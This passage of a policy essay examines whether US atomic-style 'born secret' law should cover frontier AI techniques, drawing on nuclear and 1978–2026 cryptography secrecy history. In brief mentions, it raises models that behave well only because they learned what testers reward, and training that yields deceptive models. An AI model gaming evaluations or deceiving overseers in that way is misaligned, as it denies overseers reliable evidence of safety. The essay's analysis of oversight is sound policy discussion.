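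The owners did not contest the decision, and *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001) quotes an official who called the process "non-adversarial". They had good reason to cooperate, because they could not build an enrichment plant without a government licence. The technology still changed hands after it was classified. USEC gave up on it in 2003, and General Electric took it over in 2006. Regulators licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina in 2012, but General Electric's venture never built it.

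In 2011 the department's head of classification told Secrecy News that the department had classified at least one private enrichment process besides SILEX, and that officials had long been approaching companies whose work might need review. Under a 1972 notice, "any person" working on isotope separation was to contact the Commission once a process had worked.

In all three cases officials knew whom to contact, the companies wanted something from the government, and years passed before the technology was worth much. A frontier laboratory also wants things from the government, including contracts and permission to export. But it can earn billions of dollars without a federal licence, and it might lose its lead during a delay that Brueckner could tolerate.

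### Access permits

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, companies can still apply for the access permits that the Commission introduced in 1955. A company applies for specified categories of data, and the Energy Department can suspend or revoke the permit. The regulations also require each employee to have an individual clearance before seeing the data.

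Permits grew out of a small experiment that began in 1951, when the Commission let companies join study groups on nuclear power. By December 1954 there were 18. Industry wanted access because the government had nearly all the knowledge.

AI companies produce the knowledge that the law would make secret, so a frontier laboratory would need a permit to keep using its own research. Officials could threaten to withdraw the permit, which would give them far more power over the laboratory than the Atomic Energy Commission had over a utility that could always buy another kind of power station. Congress could reduce that power by giving each laboratory an automatic permit for whatever it discovers and allowing officials to suspend it only for a serious breach of security.

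A permit system could also spread techniques among American companies, as the Commission's programme did after 1971, though the laboratory that discovered a technique would probably object.

### A research team on the day the law takes effect

Few AI researchers have security clearances and many are not American citizens, unlike most of the people who knew atomic secrets in 1946. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. These figures are dated, and a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since many foreign graduates later become American citizens.

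In early 2025 the Defense Department's agency for background checks took about eight months on average to process a top secret clearance, which requires much the same investigation as full access to Restricted Data. Non-citizens generally cannot get a clearance. A 1995 executive order allows limited access for foreigners with special expertise, but only to information that the government would release to their own country. This condition would exclude Chinese citizens from almost anything that a law aimed at China made secret.

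Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and 37% are citizens who took their first degree in the United States. If a third of the other 630 have become citizens, the team has 580 citizens and 420 non-citizens. If 20 of the citizens already hold suitable clearances, officials approve 90% of the other 560, and every case takes the average time, the result is as follows.

| | People | With access on day one | With access after eight months |
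|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens with a clearance | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Other citizens | 560 | 0 | 504 |
| Non-citizens | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 524 |

The assumptions about naturalisation, existing clearances and approvals are guesses, but changing them would still leave most of the team without access on the first day. Even if 100 people already had clearances, nine-tenths of the team could not lawfully read its latest results, including results they had produced themselves. The wait for clearance is also twice as long as the roughly four months between OpenAI's first reasoning models and DeepSeek's, so some researchers would receive permission to see a technique after rivals had matched it.

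Congress would have to let existing staff keep working while officials checked them. That would solve the problem for most citizens, but it would leave secrets with people nobody had investigated. The 420 non-citizens are a harder problem, because if the law excluded them, they would leave with everything they remembered, and many could find work at a foreign laboratory. The United States has already lost one scientist this way. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

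A law meant to keep techniques from rivals should therefore let most foreign researchers stay, with a faster check designed for the purpose and closer monitoring of the most sensitive projects. Supporters of strict secrecy could reply that a foreign government can pressure a researcher's family at home. That risk is real, but a researcher working in Beijing is under the same pressure and is also out of reach of American law. KMS Fusion could limit its hiring to citizens because it needed 40 people and had more applicants than it wanted.

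### Publishing, computing and foreign offices

Frontier laboratories already keep many of their best methods secret, so a ban on publishing them would affect the companies less than their staff. Researchers build careers on published papers, and a laboratory that can't let them publish may have to pay them more. Safety teams would lose more, because they publish so that other laboratories will adopt their methods.

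Conferences would be awkward even for people with nothing secret to present. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the American Vacuum Society withdraw invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists for a meeting on bubble memories, a kind of computer storage. According to the U.S. Congress report, the Chinese scientists were already travelling and came anyway. Officials then admitted them on conditions, including that every foreign participant sign a pledge not to pass unpublished information to the Eastern bloc. This was an export rule applied to one small meeting, whereas large AI conferences attract many thousands of people, and a speaker answering questions about a paper could easily reveal a detail the law covers.

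Many laboratories train their models in data centres owned by cloud companies. A secrecy law would require either the cloud company to obtain security clearances for technicians with access to the machines, or the laboratory to encrypt its code and logs so that the technicians cannot read them. Smaller laboratories rent whatever capacity is available, in any country, and would lose that flexibility.

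The law would be harder to apply to laboratories' foreign offices. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British researcher there might discover a covered technique. If the law copied the Atomic Energy Act, the technique would be secret under American law wherever it arose, but Britain would have no duty to enforce that. The United States made a special agreement with Australia for SILEX in 1999, before it classified anything. Congress would need similar agreements with every country where American laboratories do research. Without them, a company could avoid the law by moving a team abroad, and its American staff could no longer talk freely to colleagues there.

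The law would allow open-weight releases of only some models. A developer can publish weights without explaining how it trained them, but users must know the network's design to run it. If the design were a covered technique, nobody could release the weights. If only the training method were secret, the developer could release them, and other laboratories could still learn from the model's answers.

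### Investors and new companies

Investors need to know why a company expects to succeed, and a secret technique may be the reason. Abajian and Fishman asked the Commission to release at least its cost figures so that companies could discuss financing with investors. Securities rules already require companies to leave information classified under an executive order out of their public filings. Congress would have to extend that exception to information made secret by statute. Shareholders would then buy a stake in something the directors could not describe, and might not know that officials had just restricted the company's main advantage.

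Investors will sometimes fund a company even when the details of its work are secret, as Burmah Oil did with KMS Fusion. But Burmah was a large company making a speculative bet, while a start-up usually has to persuade several investment funds, some of which have foreign partners.

The law could harm start-ups most by restricting what people may do after leaving a large laboratory. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and engineers there often leave to found one. Trade secret law already limits what they can take with them, but a secrecy law would add the threat of prison. A founder who knew covered techniques could not use them without a permit and cleared colleagues, and would struggle to prove that a new method did not depend on an old secret. Large laboratories could meet these requirements easily and might come to welcome them. Congress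 could help new firms by letting a former employee apply for a permit before the company exists and requiring a decision within 30 days.

### Patents, trade secrets and compensation

Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. The government applied this ban to its own inventions too. By the end of 1946, it had filed 25 patent applications for wartime bomb inventions, which it kept in sealed packages. In 1979 officials opened the packages and abandoned all 25 applications, but the information in them is still Restricted Data.

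The word "only" makes the patent bar narrow. Almost every AI technique has civilian uses, so an AI law that copied the clause would block few patents. Frontier laboratories also rely more on secrecy than on patents, which require inventors to publish their inventions.

The Atomic Energy Act's section on "Compensation, awards, and royalties" gives some relief to inventors who cannot patent a weapon invention by letting them ask for an award. The Act's broader provision for just compensation covers physical things the government takes, such as nuclear material and production plants, but not a company's data. The Invention Secrecy Act is a better model for AI because it lets the owner of an invention under a secrecy order claim compensation for the damage the order causes.

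If an AI law contained no such clause, a laboratory could still sue under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In 1964 the Commission's staff considered banning private persons from sharing or receiving centrifuge data, but dropped the idea partly because a ban would have raised the property question most directly. The Commission's lawyer later concluded that the government would owe nothing because it was acting as a sovereign to protect national security, but no court tested his view.

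The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data on its pesticides in order to sell them, and the law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that much of its value lies in the owner's right to exclude others. Whether there had been a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected. Disclosure could be a taking if the data was submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not if it was submitted later, when the law expressly allowed disclosure. The Court also held that Monsanto had to seek compensation afterwards rather than an injunction beforehand.

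Classifying a trade secret keeps it from competitors, which is in one way the opposite of what happened to Monsanto. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. If the law let the laboratory keep using the method but not publish or sell it, the laboratory would retain most of the method's value and would probably lose a takings claim. The claim would be stronger if the laboratory could not use the method in practice because most of its researchers lacked clearances.

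If officials ordered the laboratory to share the method with other cleared companies, *Monsanto* would favour the laboratory. The laboratory's case would be especially good for methods it had found before the law passed. The government would answer that anyone who trained a model after that knew the terms, as the company Monsanto did after 1978. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling produce as a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. A judge might say the same about training a model at one's own expense.

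A ban on using the method would cost the laboratory the most, and its outcome in court would be the hardest to predict. The government would argue that it was preventing a danger and acquiring nothing for itself, and courts often accept that argument. If they rejected it, the government could owe the laboratory a large sum. A laboratory that had planned to spend $1 billion on computing for one model would save $900 million by using the method, and could claim at least part of that saving. The claim would shrink as rivals came closer to the same discovery.

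A duty to report findings would also put a laboratory's property at risk. When the Commission consulted the nuclear industry in 1964, companies worried that they would have to hand over commercial secrets, which in their experience the Commission had not always kept from competitors. An AI agency would hold the best methods of every laboratory in one place and would often hire people who had worked for one of those laboratories. A statute should make it a crime for officials to pass a laboratory's methods to a competitor, and entitle the laboratory to compensation if they do.

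### Whether secrecy would make AI safer

Supporters expect a secrecy law to reduce theft. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that FBI officials have warned of attacks on American AI companies by China and other states, and that OpenAI has disclosed breaches aimed at details of its model designs. It also warns that attackers will turn to the weakest partner when a well-defended target becomes too hard to breach. Legal duties covering every company that holds a secret would address that weakness better than voluntary measures by the largest companies. But Congress could impose such duties without making discoveries secret from creation. CSIS recommends treating AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would bring them government help against attacks and leave them free to publish.

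Supporters also hope the law would reduce the pressure to race. If rivals cannot copy each new method, the leader can spend more time on safety, and if they cannot see how far ahead the leader is, they may feel less need to hurry. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* rejects a similar view that its author used to hold. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The author once thought that openness would produce an intense race, won by somebody who cut corners. He now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American laboratories are doing even if the American public does not.

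Nuclear history partly supports him. The silence of American journals alerted Soviet physicists to secret work and led one of them, Georgy Flyorov, to write to Stalin in 1942, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. The AI Futures Project points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

The AI Futures Project objects mainly that secrecy leaves too few people to notice mistakes. It guesses that companies already announce new capabilities three to nine months after developing them, and expects companies to lengthen this delay. A few dozen people would then decide whether the most powerful systems were safe, and company leaders and a few officials would decide which warnings to believe. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. Even if the systems were safe, the same small group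 would control them and might use them to take or keep political power.

These predictions are speculative, but secrecy has caused safety problems before. The Manhattan Project told workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks. Quist reports that this practice seriously delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge. A safety team that does not know how another team trained a model could similarly overlook a danger.

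The essay objects to secrecy about what AI systems can do and why their makers think them safe, whereas a born secret law would cover how to build them. The essay calls for companies to publish their best test results, explain in public why they believe their systems are safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models they use internally. It also supports keeping model weights from terrorists. Congress could require nearly all of this and still keep training methods secret. The real disagreement between the two sides is whether outsiders can judge a model's safety without knowing how its developer trained it. Outsiders can often test for dangerous abilities by using the model. It is much harder to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has learned what its testers reward, and the training method may be the best evidence available on that question.

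Employees who want to raise an alarm would also face a new threat of prosecution. When Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder of the Livermore laboratory wrote to the University of California's regents about secrecy in fusion research, the Energy Department immediately classified their memo. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that the department relied more on the threat of prosecution than on the law itself. The department's deputy general counsel replied, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." An engineer who believes that a training method is producing a deceptive model can hardly explain the concern without describing the method. The law should let such an engineer take the full details to designated members of Congress and an independent inspector without permission from the laboratory or the agency.

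### Outside evaluators

In late 2026, outsiders gained more access to frontier laboratories than ever before. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. The company could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups would publish independently, but OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask for delays.

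A secrecy law that made no provision for outside evaluators would exclude most of them. A laboratory would commit an offence by showing covered research to anyone without a clearance, and evaluators who were not American citizens would probably never get one. Those with clearances would need government approval to publish. Revealing too much, which now breaches an agreement with a company, could become a crime, so evaluators would write more cautiously. A laboratory could also hide an embarrassing finding by claiming that the law required secrecy.

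Outside evaluators could still test finished models, since using a model does not disclose how its developer trained it. But they could no longer do work like METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which required looking inside the company. Anthropic heavily redacted that study, and an agency with a duty to protect secrets would be unlikely to redact less.

Congress could protect this work by giving a few evaluation organisations a legal right to see covered techniques, provisional clearances for their staff already working inside the laboratories, and a way to report directly to the relevant congressional committees. The organisations should be free to publish their conclusions and to say when secrecy has weakened the supporting evidence, even if that evidence stays secret. The agency should not choose or pay them, because it would have an interest in how they judged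 the laboratories it supervised.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models. If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act's ban on exchanging Restricted Data with other nations, a laboratory could not explain a training method to the institute until the two governments had signed an agreement.

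## What can be done without a new law: cryptography research from 1978 to 2026

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a better guide to AI secrecy than nuclear weapons are. The government produced most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons, whereas companies and universities do much of the research in cryptography. The same mathematics protects online payments and military messages, and a few pages can hold an important result. American officials have twice tried to keep private cryptography research secret without a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, first between 1978 and 1981 and again in 2026.

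### The secrecy orders of 1978

Until the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, had little competition in cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system still widely used. That summer an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineering society that presenting such work at international meetings might break the arms export rules. Hellman still presented papers at a conference that October.

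The Invention Secrecy Act gave officials stronger powers. The Patent Office screens every application and sends those on sensitive subjects to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure "might be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. "Might" sets a much lower bar than "will", the word used in section 224(b) of the Atomic Energy Act. An inventor who wilfully breaks the order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but if the two sides cannot settle, the agency pays at most 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest.

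In April 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on two private patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device. The order on his application forbade him to discuss his work with colleagues who did not already know of it. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested to Washington, and officials withdrew the order in June. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners had developed a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations, which they hoped to sell to the public. They took their case to the press, and officials withdrew the second order in October.

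Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director in 1977, later called the order on Davida a bureaucratic mistake. He defended the order on Nicolai as a close call in which he had chosen caution. Publicity was enough to get both orders lifted, without either inventor having to win in court. Officials also had a reason to lift them, since a lawsuit might have led to a ruling on whether the Act was constitutional.

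The Invention Secrecy Act did not keep the most important cryptographic inventions secret. Diffie and Hellman, and then the MIT team, published their ideas before applying for patents, which American law allows if the inventor files within a year. A secrecy order would have come too late to keep either idea from foreign readers. The Act would work poorly for AI techniques for the same reason. A frontier laboratory that keeps a training method as a trade secret files no patent application for the Patent Office to screen, and a researcher who wants credit can post the paper before filing.

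### The choice of voluntary review

Inman wanted more legal power, and in an interview with *Science* in autumn 1978 he raised the idea of giving the NSA authority over cryptography like the Energy Department's authority over atomic information. This would have made a branch of mathematics born secret. In a speech in January 1979 he called for some legal limits on publication, warning that open discussion of cryptography could damage the government's ability to read foreign communications and protect its own.

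In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had already reviewed the arms export rules for the president's science adviser. It concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint insofar as they required private researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. A statute of the kind Inman had in mind would have faced the same objection, and Congress did not pass one.

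At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Davida, Hellman, Baum, representatives of the mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel. They considered a compulsory system and in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one, as an experiment. The NSA would invite authors to send it papers on cryptography before publication. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, what it wanted removed. Authors who disagreed could ask for the opinion of a five-member committee, most of whose members the president's science adviser would choose. Authors could also refuse to submit a paper, or ignore the agency's advice, without penalty.

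Davida dissented in *The Case Against Restraints on Nongovernmental Research in Cryptography* (1981), arguing that even voluntary restraints would weaken basic research in mathematics and computing when businesses needed better ways to protect their data. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. Later events support him on the commercial point, since online shopping and banking came to depend on methods that academics had published. His advice to stay ahead is less convincing, because the NSA also feared that foreign governments would adopt published codes too strong for even the best codebreakers to break.

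### What the voluntary system achieved

Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which asked for few changes. Others sent them to the agency and to colleagues at the same time, so there was little left to suppress. The agency got an early view of the field and better relations with its researchers. It is hard to name an important discovery that this review kept from foreign readers for long.

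Those relations may have helped in 1987. At the Army's request, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, had devised the method with two colleagues. The three worked in Israel and had already presented it at conferences. Officials withdrew the order within days of learning how researchers had reacted, and cryptographers believed that the NSA had intervened on their side.

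Voluntary review also depended on the cooperation of everyone who had seen a paper. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and Xerox agreed not to publish it. Somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Gilmore had not agreed to withhold it, and no statute made it an offence to ignore the agency's objection.

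The system faded without a formal end. More cryptographers worked abroad or for companies that wanted to sell encryption, and fewer had any reason to consult the NSA. In the 1990s the government relied mainly on export controls on encryption products, a policy that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court. It relaxed most of the controls around 2000.

Inman had also hoped to extend voluntary review to other fields. In January 1982, when he was deputy director of the CIA, he told scientists that they would face harsher laws if they did not accept it for subjects such as computing and lasers. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences opposed broad controls later that year. In 1985 Ronald Reagan signed a directive that left the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted unless officials classified them. Voluntary review therefore remained limited to cryptography, a small field in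 which the NSA knew most of the authors.

### What the government and the laboratories have confirmed in 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate, more alarming advisory, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA described the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, as a "significant threat". It told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the accompanying guidance also directed operators to find and remove several encryption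 methods that are not approved for government use, including some that many websites rely on.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the federal post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

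The two companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended such testing as good practice and did not announce a pause in research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

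These facts show that two frontier laboratories can keep a dangerous finding unpublished and share it with the government without a statute requiring it, but they do not show that the government asked anyone to stop working.

### What unnamed sources say about the pause

Evidence of the pause comes from news reports. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. On 3 December the New York Times attributed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the NSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. As of 4 December,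 neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) traces the talks back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked for a pause, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

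Geo News published a fuller account by Reuters, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), on 7 December. Two unnamed sources say all three companies paused at the NSA's request. One source says Anthropic has been on hold since October, and both say Google's cryptography research effectively stopped in November. The reports agree closely enough to make a pause of some kind likely, but they may share some sources, and nobody has published the request.

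The NSA reportedly asked the laboratories not to do the research at all. If so, the request went further than the Atomic Energy Act, which does not stop a private physicist from working out a bomb design. The NSA could ask for more than the Act requires because compliance was voluntary.

### The proposed rules and the objections to them

The rules that the NSA is considering are only proposals. According to Reuters, they include:

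- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- a first look for the agency at any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking;
- limits on the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.

The agency has shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the agency intends them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which part of the government would enforce them.

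An official cannot classify a discovery that a company made with its own money, so the NSA could not impose clearances by declaring the work secret. It could instead offer companies contracts, even unpaid ones, that bound them to government security rules, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the centrifuge firms in the 1960s. A company that refused could continue its work unless the government used a different power against it.

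Sam Altman heads OpenAI, one of the companies concerned. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he described codebreaking research as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He said officials were right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees the results, but he did not say what legal authority they would use.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The unnamed sources described frustration among researchers. One said leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when everyone was looking for weaknesses in old algorithms. The other said some foreign cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it.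 The same could happen to many AI researchers under a born secret law.

One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories were also 90 days behind in codebreaking and kept working at the same pace, a 60-day pause would cut the American lead to 30 days. The calculation is crude, because Anthropic could continue to improve its models during the pause, and the 90-day figure describes models in general. But it shows that a pause reduces the lead it is meant to protect if rivals do not pause too.

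The NSA's supporters can reply that research cannot leak if nobody has done it. The pause did the United States little harm if a Chinese spy would probably have copied each American finding soon after its discovery. But if Chinese researchers were more likely to find the weaknesses independently, the pause mostly delayed the people who could have warned the public. Nobody outside the government and the laboratories has enough information to say which was more likely.

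A first look would also give the NSA a conflict of interest. The agency protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, and it could use a weakness it learned of first for spying until someone fixed it. In this case, within months of the first private talks, the agency urged everyone to change their encryption, so it seems to have put defence first. An agency that received all such findings in secret would have to make that choice each time, and the public would not know when it had chosen spying.

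The warning of 2 December also revealed part of the secret. The government could not get encryption replaced across the whole economy without revealing that something was wrong with it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography. Foreign mathematicians now know that a weakness exists and roughly where to look for it.

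### The powers behind a voluntary request

By the autumn of 2026 the government had several ways to retaliate against anyone who refused its requests, which made refusing harder. In June Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine powerful AI models before their release. According to an August column in Semafor, the government asks laboratories to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and the White House does not plan to publish the details.

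The column reports that AI safety advocates object to the secrecy, since regulators do not test medicines or cars by secret methods. It replies that the government has few good tests to hide yet, and that the main benefit is an early look at what is coming. This fairly describes a young science, but it does not explain why laboratories and the public should not know the rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that it is still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents laboratories from sharing models with foreign governments.

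On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos, its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls normally restrict what crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, but these cut off American customers for almost three weeks, without a new statute or a prior court hearing. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

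Nothing in the reports on the cryptography pause suggests that officials threatened anyone. But a company that had lost the use of its best models in June had an obvious reason to cooperate in October. It also had reasons of its own, since it depends on the same encryption as everyone else and would suffer if its research helped criminals break it.

Courts have limited this kind of pressure when it is aimed at speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending booksellers notices that certain books were objectionable, because the notices carried an implied threat of prosecution. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them in order to suppress speech. A laboratory that could show coercion would therefore have a case, but it would have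 to be willing to sue a government that could delay its next model. An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the withheld findings would have trouble showing a right to sue.

### Voluntary requests, secrecy orders and a born secret law compared

| | Voluntary request | Secrecy order | Born secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, if officials know whom to ask | Usually months, since it follows a patent application | Applies at once, but only after Congress has passed it, and officials may never hear of a discovery |
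| Reach beyond the large laboratories | Only people the agency knows and who agree | Any inventor who applies for a patent, and nobody else | Everyone in the country on paper, but few students would know that they were covered |
| Court review | Rare, because there is usually no order to challenge | An appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and lawsuits over compensation | A judge must approve any injunction, and a jury must convict |
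| Public accountability | Depends on whether officials publish the rules | Officials release the number of orders but not the inventions | Congress debates the law in public, but most rulings under it may be secret |

A voluntary request is the fastest of the three. If the reports are accurate, the NSA stopped work at three of the world's leading laboratories within a few months, while a new statute would probably have taken longer just to draft. A request can also be specific, because officials can discuss a particular finding with the people who made it and do not need a definition that covers every future case.

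Its greatest weakness is that it reaches few people. In 1981 the NSA at least issued a general invitation to cryptographers, but in 2026 it seems to have dealt with only a few companies. A university team, a start-up or a person using an open-weight model would not be contacted. A born secret law would cover them all, but it would still have little effect on people who did not recognise what they had found. Secrecy orders sometimes catch outsiders like Nicolai, because they have to come forward to get a patent.

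Informal means compare less well on court review and accountability. A voluntary system is less burdensome for a laboratory that wants to cooperate, but for everyone else it can be the most opaque of the three. Nicolai received a document that he could show to a newspaper, and *The Progressive*'s editors got a hearing and a written judgment. The public learned of the 2026 request from unnamed sources, and a researcher whose project stopped because of it has nothing to appeal. Someone who worries about secret government power could therefore prefer a narrow statute to the present arrangement, while still opposing a born secret one.

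A president could use an executive order to return voluntary review to the design of 1981, which would make it more accountable without a new statute. The government could publish the subjects on which it wanted to see papers, promise an answer within 30 days, give reasons, and let a committee with a majority of outsiders hear disagreements. It could also report each year how many papers it had received and how many changes it had requested. The order should promise that a laboratory's refusal would not affect the review of its models, although researchers might not believe this while the rules of that review were secret.

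### Whether the same approach would work for AI techniques

A weakness in an encryption method is dangerous until people replace the method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Once most of the economy has done the same, the weakness will matter much less, though it could still expose old messages that someone has recorded. Keeping the weakness secret therefore protects people while they switch methods, and the secrecy can end roughly when most of them have switched.

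A more efficient way to train an AI model has no such remedy, because nobody can update the world's computers to stop it from working. If the government asked a laboratory to withhold the method until it was safe to publish, neither side could say when that would be. The laboratory would have to keep its voluntary promise for as long as the danger lasted, while rivals caught up.

The laboratories' interests would also depend on the request. They already hide many training methods from competitors, so most would readily agree not to publish them. They would resist a request to stop using a method that cut their costs by nine-tenths. The pause that the NSA reportedly requested was not so expensive, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not make their money by breaking codes. It is good evidence that laboratories will give up a sensitive sideline when the government asks, but only weak evidence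 that they would do the same with their main business.

Voluntary measures could therefore do much of what a statute would to keep techniques from rivals, since the large laboratories' interests mostly match the government's. They would miss the researcher who wants to publish and has no reason to consult anyone, and the First Amendment protects that researcher best against a general ban. If the government wanted to slow development everywhere, a request would probably fail as soon as one important laboratory refused, so the government would need binding rules. Those rules would have to limit the training and use of models, which a secrecy law does not do.
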